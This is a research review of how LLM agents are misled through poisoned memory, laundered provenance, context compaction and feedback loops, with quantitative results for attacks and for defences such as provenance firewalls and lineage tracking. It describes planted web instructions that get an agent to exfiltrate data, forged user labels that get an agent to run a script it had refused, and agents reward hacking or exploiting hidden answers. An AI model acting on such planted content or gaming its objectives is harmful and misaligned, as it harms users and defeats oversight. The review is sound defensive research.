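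Wang, Lou and colleagues also reran the other two attacks, MINJA and MemoryGraft, on maths problems under the same conditions as their own attack, OEP. They added an auditor, an LLM that screened inputs and memories for harmful content, factual errors and faulty logic. The auditor cut MINJA's success rate from 69% to 15% and MemoryGraft's from 53% to 5%, but OEP's only from 59% to 40%. An auditor can detect false records, but in OEP the error appears only when the agent generalises. Few attacks have targeted this step. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that reflection was the least attacked stage of an agent's cycle.

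### When true records mislead

OEP raises the possibility that an agent could go wrong even if everything in its memory were true. Until recently there was no standard way to test this. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced one, which manipulates memory formation at five points using 1,016 pairs of clean and poisoned cases.

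They ran it on six models from 2026 and counted only questions that a model answered as intended both without memory and with a clean memory. The success rate is the share of those questions where the manipulated memory led the model to give the attacker's answer. The ranges below come from the multiple-choice version.

| Point of manipulation | What changes | Success rate across six models |
|---|---|---|
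| Content | The attacker writes the final memory entry | 20–91% |
| Evidence | Fabricated records replace part of a true history | 19–79% |
| Scope | The records are true, but support a policy outside the contexts where it works | 47–71% |
| Selection | The agent keeps a skewed subset of true records | 52–84% |
| Path | The agent processes the same true records in a different order | 37–95% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in every row, but it still adopted the attacker's answer in about 20% of cases when the memory contained fabrications, and in 52% when the records were true but badly selected. Its ability to reject false records protected it much less against a misleading sample of true ones. Free-form answers gave similar results, with average attack success rates between 49% and 87%, depending on the model.

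The selection test is the most relevant to feedback loops because an agent can skew its own sample, as the purchasing agent does by never ordering from B. When Pan and colleagues gave two models the full pool of records instead of the skewed subset, the share of intended answers rose from 29% to 96% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48% to 94% for Claude Sonnet 5. The full pool also contained more evidence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance, but both models could use the missing records well when given them.

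The order of the records also mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the intended answer 78% of the time when it processed the records in random order, but only 42% of the time in a harmful order chosen by the researchers. The size of this effect depends on how the memory system updates its entries. A-MemGuard, a defence that looks for consensus among memories, reduced the ordering attack's success rate on this model from 57% to 21%, but did nothing to stop the selection attack.

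Pan and colleagues imposed these conditions directly, so their success rates don't measure how easily an outsider could create those conditions. An attacker who can submit conversations may have no control over which ones the agent keeps. But an agent's normal retention policy could produce a skewed sample or an unlucky order without any attacker, and the resulting memory would be equally misleading.

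### Errors that outlast the original record

Deleting a bad record may not stop the loop. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) explain why in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, again for agents with no attacker. They distinguish trajectories, which record what an agent did and observed, from abstractions, which are the rules, summaries and skills it infers from them. A mistaken rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and the trajectory records those actions. When the agent later looks for lessons in the trajectory, it may infer the same mistaken rule again, which the paper calls "error reproduction". This can happen even after someone has deleted the first rule, because the trajectories it influenced remain.

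They write the probability of one such step as a product:

$$P(\text{a flagged rule leads to another that the agent stores}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

A flagged rule is one their audit marked as probably harmful. When the agent writes a new rule, $q$ is the probability that it draws on trajectories produced with a flagged rule in context. If it does, $\alpha$ is the probability that the new rule is also flagged, and $\eta$ is the probability that the agent then stores it. If the three values were 50%, 40% and 90%, their product would be 18%. Deleting the original rule leaves the old trajectories in memory, so $q$ may not fall. One could prevent the new rule from being stored by blocking it directly, or interrupt the process earlier by keeping those trajectories out of the agent's input. The formula describes a single step and doesn't predict whether errors will multiply over many steps.

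Some evidence suggests that this happens in practice. The audit flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points in one setting. This could happen without any inheritance if hard tasks both retrieve certain rules more often and generate poor new ones. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou accept that the audit can't establish a cause, and they don't have the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the gaps are.

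In a separate test, an agent attempted 30 tasks with skills that were deliberately right or wrong, or with no skills. It completed 40% with the right skills, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. The direct effect of the wrong skills was therefore small, since the agent completed only about one fewer task with them than with none. But the test didn't let the agent form new rules from its failures, so it couldn't show whether the harm would have grown.

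### Rebuilding guidance for each task

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps trajectories and their outcomes but never stores abstractions. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar trajectories and may turn them into guidance, which it discards once the task is over. It has four options: to read the trajectories as they are, to extract useful patterns of action from past successes, to draw up a broader strategy from those successes, or to derive warnings from past failures. After an initial period of trying all four, it normally chooses the option with the highest value of

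$$\hat r_\mu + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{\max(n_\mu, 1)}}$$

Here $\hat r_\mu$ is the average score of option $\mu$ on similar past tasks, weighted towards the closest and most recent. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, minus a small penalty if producing the guidance took an extra call to the model. $N$ is the number of similar tasks consulted, at most ten, and $n_\mu$ is the number of those on which the agent used option $\mu$. The second term favours options with few trials, and the constant $c$, set to 0.5, controls how strongly.

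The researchers tested the design on simulated household chores, online shopping and school-level science experiments, using three models. Agents trained on 50 tasks in each of ten rounds and then attempted tasks they had not seen. Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of these on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only trajectories, 49.0% for those that stored only abstractions and 49.3% for those that stored both. It also made the fewest model calls on average.

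To measure the effect of discarding the guidance, they compared the design with a version that saved it for later tasks.

| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance saved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

In this comparison, blocking one path from the agent's output to its later input helped in all four settings, but the benefit may not come from stopping errors from reproducing. In another shopping test, the researchers gave Anti-Persistence permanent access to a set of skills that GPT-5.5 had vetted. Success fell from 56% to 44%, even though the agent could not add to the set and so no faulty skill could reproduce within it. Permanent advice can evidently do harm just by fitting the current task poorly.

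Anti-Persistence stores both successes and failures, and it records each trajectory's outcome so the agent can treat a failure as a warning. Xiong and colleagues instead advise saving only good work. In their earlier study, the agents that stored everything retrieved failures as examples to follow. Both approaches require a correct judgment of whether a task succeeded. The simulated environment provided that judgment in these experiments, but an agent that grades its own work may label a wrong decision a success.

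An attacker could exploit this dependence. MINJA hides its poison in records of questions and the agent's reasoning, and Anti-Persistence would keep those records. At the end of a task, the design would discard any rule that OEP had led the agent to infer. But if the hostile cases remained in memory as successes, the agent could infer the same rule the next time it retrieved them. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou tested only errors that no attacker had provoked, so we don't know how the design would perform against either attack.

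### Repeated mistakes within one session

A model can imitate its past errors even without a memory store, because it also rereads its own earlier steps during a long task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many steps and edited the history to contain a chosen proportion of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more the model made in later steps, and larger models were no less prone to this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They did not find it in the models they tested that reason at length before answering.

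Reasoning may help less against stored examples than in the running-total task, where the model has everything it needs to calculate each step correctly and can ignore the bad history. The purchasing agent's records contain no information about how B delivers, so even careful reasoning about them can't reveal it. OEP's success against GPT-5.4 also suggests that stored experience can still mislead newer models, although that experiment tested rules formed from an attacker's cases, not a model's reaction to its own mistakes.

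## How summaries turn outside text into the agent's own knowledge

Stored examples can mislead an agent even if its memory correctly records who did what. Summaries can also destroy that record. Provenance is the record of where information first came from and what else derives from it. If an agent rewrites outside content without keeping its provenance, the content may later pass for the agent's own knowledge or the user's wish, which researchers call laundering.

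Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, gives the example of an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page says to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. Laundering then takes four steps:

1. The agent reads the page, which the software still marks as outside content.
2. The agent summarises the page in its own words, and any wording that looked like an attack disappears.
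3. The memory system saves the summary as a note by the agent, without mentioning the page.
4. Weeks later, the user asks about backups. The agent retrieves the note, takes it for its own knowledge or a standing wish of the user, and sends the list.

Louck describes two other ways an outside claim can gain undeserved trust. A trusted tool may repeat it, for instance when a company database returns text that originally came from a web page. Or an attacker may plant the claim in several places to fake a consensus.

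Laundering can also make one source look like several without any help from the attacker. Suppose an agent reads on a web page that a supplier delivers late, saves this as something the user said, and copies it into the company's supplier list. The next time it checks, it finds the claim on the web page, in the user's recorded preferences and in a company database. Even if the agent counts each origin only once, it will count three, because the claim is labeled with a different origin in each place.

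### False origin without immediate harm

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured laundering separately from the harm it causes. (This is not the team behind LoopTrap.) In the first of two tasks, a model read outside content containing an attacker's suggestion and wrote a short memory. In the second, an agent retrieved this memory and could take a high-risk action the user had not authorised. Many of the scenarios used tools from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel, office and chat tasks under attack.

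The small model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories for the AgentDojo scenarios, which included 96 malicious cases. In about 95 of these cases, the memory presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation (a laundering rate of 0.990). In about 8, the agent took the unauthorised action in the second task (an attack success rate of 0.083).

When the agent stored the raw text instead, the attack succeeded every time. Summarising therefore prevented most of the immediate harm, but it gave almost all the content a false origin. Xu and colleagues conclude that a low attack success rate doesn't make a memory safe. This is plausible, since a later task might give the agent a better opportunity to act on the memory. But they tested each memory on only one later task, so the experiment can't show how much harm would eventually follow or whether the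 agent's own work would reinforce the claim.

Across the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral models that wrote memories for the AgentDojo scenarios, the laundering rate stayed between 0.958 and 1.000. These models are fairly small and old, however, and their instructions asked for helpful memories without asking them to keep track of sources. Source notes evidently do little good unless something makes the agent respect them. When the instructions asked for visible notes on provenance, the attack success rate with Qwen2.5-3B rose from 0.083 to 0.219, perhaps because the fuller notes preserved more of the details needed for the action.

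### Forced summaries in long sessions

Even an agent without a long-term memory feature can't avoid compaction in a long enough session. Once the conversation fills the model's input, the software around the model, called the harness, has a model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested this step in nine open-source coding agents.

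Before compaction, the harness records whether each message came from the user or from a tool. Five of the harnesses (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) lose this information when they turn the conversation into one long text with a written label in front of each message. They don't neutralise similar labels inside a file or web page, so an attacker can plant a line that imitates the user's label and claims that the user has already approved a command. The summarising model, working as intended, then records the approval as the user's. Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue store the sender in a separate field, which text in a web page can't change.

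Dabirsiaghi ran the same attack 15 times on each harness, using three models. The summary presented the forged approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of runs on the five harnesses with written labels, and in no runs on the other four. In a separate test with pi, removing the forged label but keeping the same words reduced laundering from 87% to 6%. Most of the laundering in these tests thus came from a programming error that developers can fix, whereas in Xu and colleagues' experiments the model dropped the source when it rewrote the text.

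Dabirsiaghi then examined whether agents would act on the false memory. In a test of stated plans, agents planned to avoid a file in 92% of cases after a laundered instruction to leave it alone, compared with 98% after a genuine instruction and 6% with no instruction. To test actions, he gave a new agent the summary and let it run commands in an isolated environment. After short sessions, it ran the attacker's command in five of five trials. After sessions of more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it did so in two of five. The forged approval still appeared in every summary, but less prominently after long sessions. A genuine approval produced the same rates, which suggests that the agent had not detected the forgery.

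The most realistic test used the complete pi agent and a scripted user. The agent fetched a setup guide from the attacker's server, inspected the script the guide recommended and refused to run it. After compaction, the user asked only what came next. The agent then ran the script in three of six sessions with the forged line and in none of five without it. Dabirsiaghi did not count a sixth session without the line, in which the agent had run the script before compaction. If the line had no effect, all three executions would still fall in the sessions with it about 12% of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence.

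The summaries are better evidence of the mechanism. In one recorded session, the agent had refused the script, but the summary written during compaction kept the agent's concerns and added that the user had now approved it. The approval was forged, and the web page that would have shown this was no longer in the model's input.

The agent's earlier output can also protect it if that output survives compaction. In another of Dabirsiaghi's tests, the transcript contained a detailed, scripted refusal. The agent ran the command in only one of 40 trials with forged text, even when the attacker had added a fake safety check. The forged approval still reached most of the summaries, but the agent's reasons for refusing usually did too.

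Repeated compaction preserved the forged claim without strengthening it. Dabirsiaghi compacted 54 conversations five times in a row. After the first round, whether the summary contained the claim never changed, and whether it attributed the claim to the user changed in only two conversations. The agent carried out no tasks during the test, so the test couldn't show whether acting on the claim would generate further support for it.

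### Summaries that return in the user's name

Keeping senders in a separate field protects the text that goes into the summariser, but laundering can also happen when the summary returns to the agent's context. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and in every one the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Codex, which had a laundering rate of zero in Dabirsiaghi's test, does this when it compacts on the user's computer. The summary may correctly attribute a claim to a document, but software that checks only the sender will treat the whole summary as the user's words.

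Some security software does this. Progent, for instance, derives a list of permitted actions from the latest user message. Fei and colleagues had Progent derive a new list for every request, because a list fixed at the start prevented the agent from completing most later tasks. In one test, the user named an account for the rent, an attacker's notice gave a different account as plain information, and the user later asked the agent to pay. Progent never permitted payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but when it worked from the summary, it did so in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and in 59% with another.

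The models that wrote the summaries often flagged planted instructions as suspicious, but seldom flagged false data. Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit to how well any system can do this if it sees only text and doesn't know who wrote which part:

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

Here $p_L$ is the probability that the system permits an action when the record it relies on is legitimate, and $p_A$ is the probability when an attacker wrote the record. The right-hand side measures the difference between texts containing legitimate records and texts containing forged ones, from 0 if they follow the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. If the difference is 0.2 and the system accepts 95% of legitimate records, it must also accept at least 75% of forged ones. If the imitation is perfect, the difference is zero, and no filter or better summariser can distinguish forged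 records from legitimate ones.

This limit matters especially for feedback loops because they can start with an ordinary false claim. A false review saying that a supplier delivers late is harder to spot on a web page than an instruction to transfer money.

Fei and colleagues address this by giving the security software the user's original messages, which the harness authenticates on arrival and copies unchanged across compaction. In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, no attacker's action went through. The method protects the list of permitted actions, but the agent still reads the summary, so a false claim there can influence what it believes.

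Dabirsiaghi proposes neutralising imitation labels before compaction, which should reduce the attack to roughly the 6% seen without a label. He also tested a program that compares each wish the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the laundering and wrongly relabelled 2% of legitimate statements. A stricter version that required the user's exact words rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate statements because good summaries paraphrase. He did not test the program against attackers who knew about it.

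### Reasoning that outlasts its source

An agent can turn outside text into its own words even within a single task, before it has summarised or saved anything. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning stays in their input. If an agent reads a planted instruction and writes that it should follow it, the agent's own statement remains in the input even if the instruction is deleted.

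*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that deals with both the outside text and the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it. When an agent proposes a risky action, a smaller model estimates how much less likely the action would be without the user's request, and without each piece of outside text. If a piece of outside text has more influence than the user's request, another model removes the suspicious instructions from it. The defence then replaces the agent's reasoning after that text with a neutral placeholder, and the agent decides again.

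When the researchers cleaned the outside text but left the agent's reasoning in place, attacks succeeded in 1.75% of cases on average. When they also removed the reasoning, the rate fell to 0.29%. This comparison resembles the blocked-path test because both versions cleaned the source, but only the second kept the agent's output from returning as input. The difference of 1.46 percentage points indicates that poisoned reasoning can have its own effect, though a small one in these tests. Cleaning the source text alone stopped the great majority of attacks.

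### Checking recorded authority before an action

Xu and colleagues propose a defence called the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall. The model writes the text of each memory, but the surrounding software records where the information came from, based on the channel through which it arrived. The model can't edit this record, so a note that claims to have the user's approval gains nothing by it. The firewall ranks sources from unknown and external, through trusted tools and the user's history, up to explicit user confirmation and the system itself. A claim $q$ in memory can have no more authority than the least trusted observation $o_i$ that supports it:

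$$\text{authority}(q) \preceq \min_i\, \text{authority}(o_i)$$

Only a recorded approval for the specific user, target and type of action can raise a memory's authority. Before the agent uses a tool, the firewall identifies the memories that supplied the action's target, such as an account or web address, and compares their authority with the risk of the action. Memories from external sources are enough for reading a page, but following a saved workflow requires memories from the user's history. Sending, deleting, buying or changing a password requires a recorded confirmation from the user. If the firewall can't match the target to particular memories, it uses the authority of the least trusted memory retrieved.

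The table shows how variants of the design performed on 30 malicious and 12 legitimate synthetic tasks, with memories written by Qwen2.5-3B. A dash means the researchers' comparison gives no figure.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | – |
| Search for signs of the source after summarising | 87% | – |
| Filter for suspicious content | 27% | 50% |
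| Source notes in the memory text, without enforcement | 97% | – |
| Source notes with a filter that enforces them | 0% | 0% |
| Action check without reliable provenance | 0% | 100% |
| Full firewall | 0% | 0% |

Once a summary has lost the source of its information, searching the text can't recover it. Recording the source doesn't help either unless the system enforces rules based on it, and an action check without provenance stops attacks only by blocking every action. The results support combining recorded provenance with enforcement, but they don't show that the full firewall is better than the simpler filter, which did equally well on these tasks.

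The firewall allowed every legitimate action in this comparison, but each of those tasks included a recorded confirmation from the user, which is what the firewall looks for. In 50 other cases without a recorded confirmation, it always stopped the action until the user confirmed it. It also blocked some confirmed actions when the agent failed to retrieve the confirmation. With 20 distracting memories in the store, the firewall blocked 21% of legitimate actions when the agent retrieved ten memories and 1% when it retrieved twenty.

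The defence also depends on accurate labels. When 20% of the provenance records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%. Forging 10% of the confirmations let about 9% of attacks succeed, and labelling 10% of risky actions as less risky let about 11% of attacks succeed.

### Tracing the ancestry of a note

A note often draws on several older notes, which themselves draw on others. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a system of the same name that records this ancestry. Each memory entry lists its writer, its trust level and its parents, the older entries that influenced it. Each parent has a weight that estimates its influence. A digital signature covers the whole record, so nobody without the writer's key can change it unnoticed, and a tamper-evident log tracks all entries.

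Signatures alone can't prevent laundering because the agent did write the laundered note. MemLineage therefore follows the links between entries. If every link from an outside source to a note has a weight above a chosen threshold, the note inherits an untrusted label. The agent can still read it, but the system refuses sensitive actions that rely on it.

Ouyang and Hou try three ways of setting the weights: treating all parents alike, asking a second language model to judge their influence, or measuring how much attention the agent's model paid to each. Mistakes matter more as chains get longer. To illustrate this, they assume that the weight of the $K$th link is

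$$w_K = 0.9 \times 0.7^{K-1}$$

The first five weights are then 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, MemLineage would track the poison through four rewritings but lose it at the fifth. For chains of this length, Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10. A feedback loop could easily create longer chains because the agent may rewrite its last note in every decision cycle. Lowering the threshold further would help but would also mark more harmless notes as untrusted.

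In scripted tests without calls to a real model, MemLineage stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while a version with only signatures and the log stopped one. Ouyang and Hou also used a real model in six AgentDojo banking scenarios they had deliberately made vulnerable. Attacks succeeded in all six with no defence or with signatures alone, and in none with MemLineage. In both sets of tests, the attackers followed a fixed plan and didn't adapt their text to mislead the estimates of influence.

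### Fixing the origin when a memory is written

Louck argues that a defence is unsafe if it bases its trust in a memory on the memory's content or on links inferred from that content, because laundering can change both. He calls such a defence malleable. Formally, a defence $D$ gives each memory $x$ one of three trust levels: untrusted, agent or trusted. It is malleable if some sequence of laundering steps $L$ can raise the level without approval from the user or a trusted source:

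$$D(L(x)) > D(x)$$

Louck's proposed remedy is to record a memory's origin when it is written and pass that origin on to everything derived from the memory. He supports this with three results, which he calls theorems. For each one, a program checked every state that a small model of an agent's memory could reach. The program found a way for outside text to cause a forbidden action when trust depended on content or on links inferred from it, and also when the system did not record origins at the time of writing. With recorded origins and strict rules for raising trust, it found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states.

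The results rest on several assumptions:

- The system labels the origin of every memory correctly, and the attacker can't forge the label.
- The attacker can't break the cryptography or control the channel through which the user authorises actions.
- Rewriting can remove the link between a note and its source.
- Outside information can support a restricted action only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises the action.
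- The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions.

Louck extends the safety result towards memories of any size with a further argument, part of which he checked by program and part by hand. The negative result establishes only that malleable defences have at least one hole, not how often a real attacker would find it.

MemLineage avoids part of the problem because it labels outside content when it arrives and signs the label. But when the agent derives a new note, the note's label depends on how much the source is estimated to have influenced it. If a language model makes the estimate, an attacker may be able to word the source so that the estimate falls below the threshold and the note isn't labeled untrusted. Ouyang and Hou guarantee only that the untrusted label survives while every link stays above the threshold. This is compatible with Louck's result, which assumes that links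 can break, so his objection still applies to MemLineage when a language model estimates influence.

MemLineage could avoid this problem by treating every entry in the model's input as a strong parent, whatever the text said. The label would then depend on recorded origins rather than inferred influence. Louck accepts this, and says that a lineage system with reliable origin labels would become an instance of his own approach. But MemLineage would lose its main advantage, which is the ability to distinguish notes that depend on an outside source from those the agent merely wrote after reading one.

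Louck also tested a MemLineage-style rule, not the original system, on three models. One version allowed an action if it couldn't determine the source, and the other blocked it. The table gives each attack's success rate, followed by the share of legitimate actions allowed.

| Defence | Direct attack | Agent's summary | Trusted tool repeats claim | Planted consensus | Legitimate, clear source | Legitimate, unclear source |
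|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, allows unclear cases | 0% | 78% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage, blocks unclear cases | 0% | 0% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Origin fixed at writing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Blocking unclear cases closed the route through summaries, but it also blocked every legitimate action whose source was unclear. It did not close the route through trusted tools, because the tool's answer came with a genuine link to a trusted source. Whether the original MemLineage would fail in the same way depends on how it records a tool's inputs. Ouyang and Hou recognise that an attacker may influence a trusted tool's answers, and they classify those answers as only semi-trusted.

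Louck's system labels a tool's output according to the least trusted information that went into the call. If the agent asks a trusted tool to process text from a web page, the output gets the page's label. The system can apply this rule without estimating how much each input influenced the output, but the untrusted label may spread widely in an agent that reads web pages all day.

He removed parts of the system in turn to see what each contributed, and averaged the results over eight models. Without origin labels, the attacks succeeded as often as with no defence, between 22% and 44% of the time depending on how the attacker disguised them. Without confirmation by trusted sources, no attack succeeded, but completion of legitimate tasks fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the tamper-evident log changed neither rate, because the log is used only for later inspection.

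The full system automatically allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed, but the user had to approve each unconfirmed one based on outside information. Louck regards this as correct behaviour for payments and similar actions. How often users would have to approve actions in practice depends on how often an agent's ordinary work relies on unconfirmed outside information, which the tests don't measure.

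### Beliefs that need no permission

These defences were designed to prevent unauthorised actions, but a feedback loop may not require any. Louck reports that false memories still biased answers at a high rate under every defence he tested, including his own. The firewall also lets agents use external memories as context. The purchasing agent is allowed to order from either supplier, so it could keep avoiding B and recording its reasons without attempting an unauthorised action.

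Origin labels would still help with such a loop if each new note inherited them, because software could then trace many notes back to one web page. But the labels must also persist outside the agent's memory. Louck's rule for tools applies to what the agent puts into a call. If the agent copied the claim about B into two company databases months ago, a later search for "supplier B" would contain nothing untrusted, and both databases might count as independent confirmation. To prevent this, the system would have to restrict or label the original database entries.

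## Loops that run through accounts, markets and published documents

An agent's actions can change what it reads later, even if it never records what it believes. Suppose the purchasing agent keeps no notes, but the company's ordering system marks a supplier as inactive after six months without an order. The agent avoids B because of the false claim on the web page, the system marks B as inactive, and the agent then treats this status as another reason to avoid B. In this example the agent's output returns as input through an order record, but it can also return through an account balance, a market price or a published page. Few experiments have studied such paths, and some of the most dramatic results do not involve a loop.

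### Feedback without an attacker

Pan, Jones and colleagues (not the MemForm team) gave an early account of the mechanism in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). A model's outputs affect the world, which in turn affects its later outputs. In their example, an agent told to increase engagement on Twitter may retrieve its earlier tweets and make them more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. They call this in-context reward hacking, which happens when a model in use, without further training, pursues its objective in a way that has harmful side effects.

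The researchers distinguish two processes. In output refinement, the agent keeps revising its output in response to feedback, as with the tweets. In policy refinement, it changes its general approach to the task. Tests that use a fixed list of questions miss both, because the model's answer to one question has no effect on the next.

The Twitter agent gets accurate feedback, since controversial tweets do attract more engagement, but its objective ignores toxicity. An attacker could exploit the same loop by faking the feedback, for instance with automated accounts that reward certain posts. *COBALT* (2026) comes closer to this case by giving incorrect test cases as feedback to models that write code over several attempts. Even recent models often adapted their code to the faulty tests. Training on such feedback reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

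*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) examines whether taking one such shortcut leads to more. Models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory that carried over between games and a hidden copy of the solution they could find. Three models often needed several games to discover the shortcut, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two others never used it. The researchers call the behaviour "addictive", but the result fits persistence just as well as reinforcement, since a model whose memory records where to find the answer can simply look there again.

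### False readings of a trading account

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a trading agent receives false information about its own account. Each agent started with $5,000 and could trade about 100 stocks from the Nasdaq-100. The tests replayed real prices from one October and left out trading costs. They compared an adaptive agent, which chooses which tools to use, with a procedural agent, which follows fixed stages of analysis, decision and execution.

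In the state-tampering test, the attacker changed what the agent saw when it looked up its holdings, while a separate log kept the true figures. The adaptive agent kept buying the target stock because it always saw that it held none, while the procedural agent always saw the same positive holding and so kept selling. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and must buy them back later. The procedural agent therefore owed more and more shares while their price rose, and its $5,000 shrank to about $1,900.

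The table compares each agent's normal performance with its performance under tampering.

| Measure | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| Return over the month | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |
| Largest single holding, average | 26% → 44% | 13% → 98% |
| Largest single holding, peak | 39% → 63% | 19% → 100% |
| Average market position, relative to capital | 75% → 88% | 21% → 647% |
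| Largest fall from a peak | 2.3% → 3.1% | 1.6% → 92% |
| Size of price swings (volatility) | 14% → 20% | 9% → 890% |
| Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) | 5.7 → 5.3 | 2.9 → 2.0 |

The attack made the adaptive agent richer, but only because it concentrated the agent's money in a stock that happened to rise. The largest holding averaged 44% of the portfolio, so Yan and colleagues overstate the concentration when they describe the result as effectively a single-stock strategy. The procedural agent lost most of its money, yet its Sharpe ratio stayed positive. This can happen when returns swing widely. For example, a gain of 100% followed by a loss of 60% averages a 20% gain but leaves the account 20% smaller. Standard performance measures can evidently hide this kind of attack.

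Yan and colleagues write that false readings can steer both agents into "extreme and self-reinforcing failure regimes". The losses were extreme, but a simple model shows why "self-reinforcing" is the wrong word. Let $h_t$ be the agent's true holding at step $t$, $o_t$ the holding it sees, and $h^*$ the holding it wants. If it trades the difference, then

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + (h^* - o_t)$$

With accurate readings, $o_t = h_t$, so the agent reaches $h^*$ and stops. If it always sees zero, it buys $h^*$ at every step. An agent that wants 10 shares then holds 10, then 20, then 30. Its exposure grows, but its mistake is no larger at the twentieth step than at the first.

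The attack doesn't meet the last of the three conditions for a feedback loop, because the agent's purchases never change the false reading of its position. It blocks the feedback that would normally lead the agent to stop buying. The attacker has to supply the false reading at every step, and if the tampering ended, the agent would see its true position the next time it checked. A loop couldn't run through prices either, because replayed prices don't respond to trades.

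The agents' cash is a possible exception. Buying uses up cash, which restrains the adaptive agent, but short selling brings cash in. The procedural agent's reported cash balance rose, and if this encouraged it to place larger orders, there was a real loop. The researchers didn't test for this.

A loop is more plausible in another of their tests. The attacker periodically added invented trades to the file where the agent stores its positions. The agent then made real trades based on these false holdings, and those trades became part of the same history. The adaptive agent's return fell from 7.81% to 1.88%, and the procedural agent's from 0.99% to −0.17%. The losses built up gradually, which could result from a loop or from the repeated injections alone. A test with a single injection followed by several weeks of normal trading would distinguish the two explanations.

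False prices can also lead an agent to misjudge what its own account holds. In one recorded episode, the attacker faked a crash in two stocks, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on them. The next day the attacker faked a recovery, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent did nothing because it wrongly believed it still held nine Apple shares. Nobody had planted that belief, and the researchers don't show whether it influenced later trades.

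### When false data arrives at every turn

If an attacker can falsify the data at every turn, the agent's own records may add little to the harm. *Sell Me This Stock*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this with eight models that gave investment advice in 23-turn conversations, each run once with true market data and once with manipulated data. With manipulated data, the agents recommended stocks too risky for the user in 65% to 99% of turns. When only the current turn's data was false, 95% of these unsuitable recommendations still occurred.

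The design is easier to follow in *AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version with seven models. Every turn started with a fresh context, and only a small memory carried over. The memory held the user's risk tolerance, goals and constraints, and up to five stocks from the latest recommendation. Among other changes, the attack reversed the five-point risk scale by replacing each score $r$ with $6 - r$, so the riskiest stocks looked safest.

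In that version, the agents made unsuitable recommendations in 94.8% of turns when only the current data was false, and in 92.6% when the memory was contaminated too. Contaminated memory alone changed the lists of recommended stocks about half as much as the full attack did. But the rate of unsuitable recommendations was already so high that contaminated memory could not raise it much.

The memory's design also made a feedback loop unlikely, because the agent chose the user's goals and constraints from fixed lists and had nowhere to save a false claim about a stock. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker who controls every reading doesn't need a feedback loop, but it provides much less evidence about an attacker who gets a single false reading through.

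None of the agents questioned the data on their own. When the researchers added a check against the model's own knowledge, a frontier model flagged the manipulation in 99% to 100% of turns, but its recommendations became no more suitable. Asking agents to verify their answers also failed, because the agents checked those answers against the same false data. Recognising poisoned data would therefore not necessarily stop a loop, since the data can evidently still change the agent's output.

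### Notes and prices that agents create themselves

Trading agents can also influence themselves through their own notes. In *RetailAgent*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed models anonymised price histories from a single trading day. Each model repeatedly chose whether to hold a stock or stay out, then saw what the stock did next. Even after the researchers allowed for how often each model held the stock, returns tended to be worse while the model held it than while the model stayed out. Shuffling the order of the decisions greatly weakened this effect, so it came from bad timing.

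When the agents could read their own earlier memories, they stuck more closely to their existing policy. Their timing also got worse on days when they used both options. This resembles the blocked-path test and suggests that such notes can entrench a bad habit. But nobody had planted a false claim, and the stock's price didn't depend on the agents' choices, so any feedback ran through the notes, not the market.

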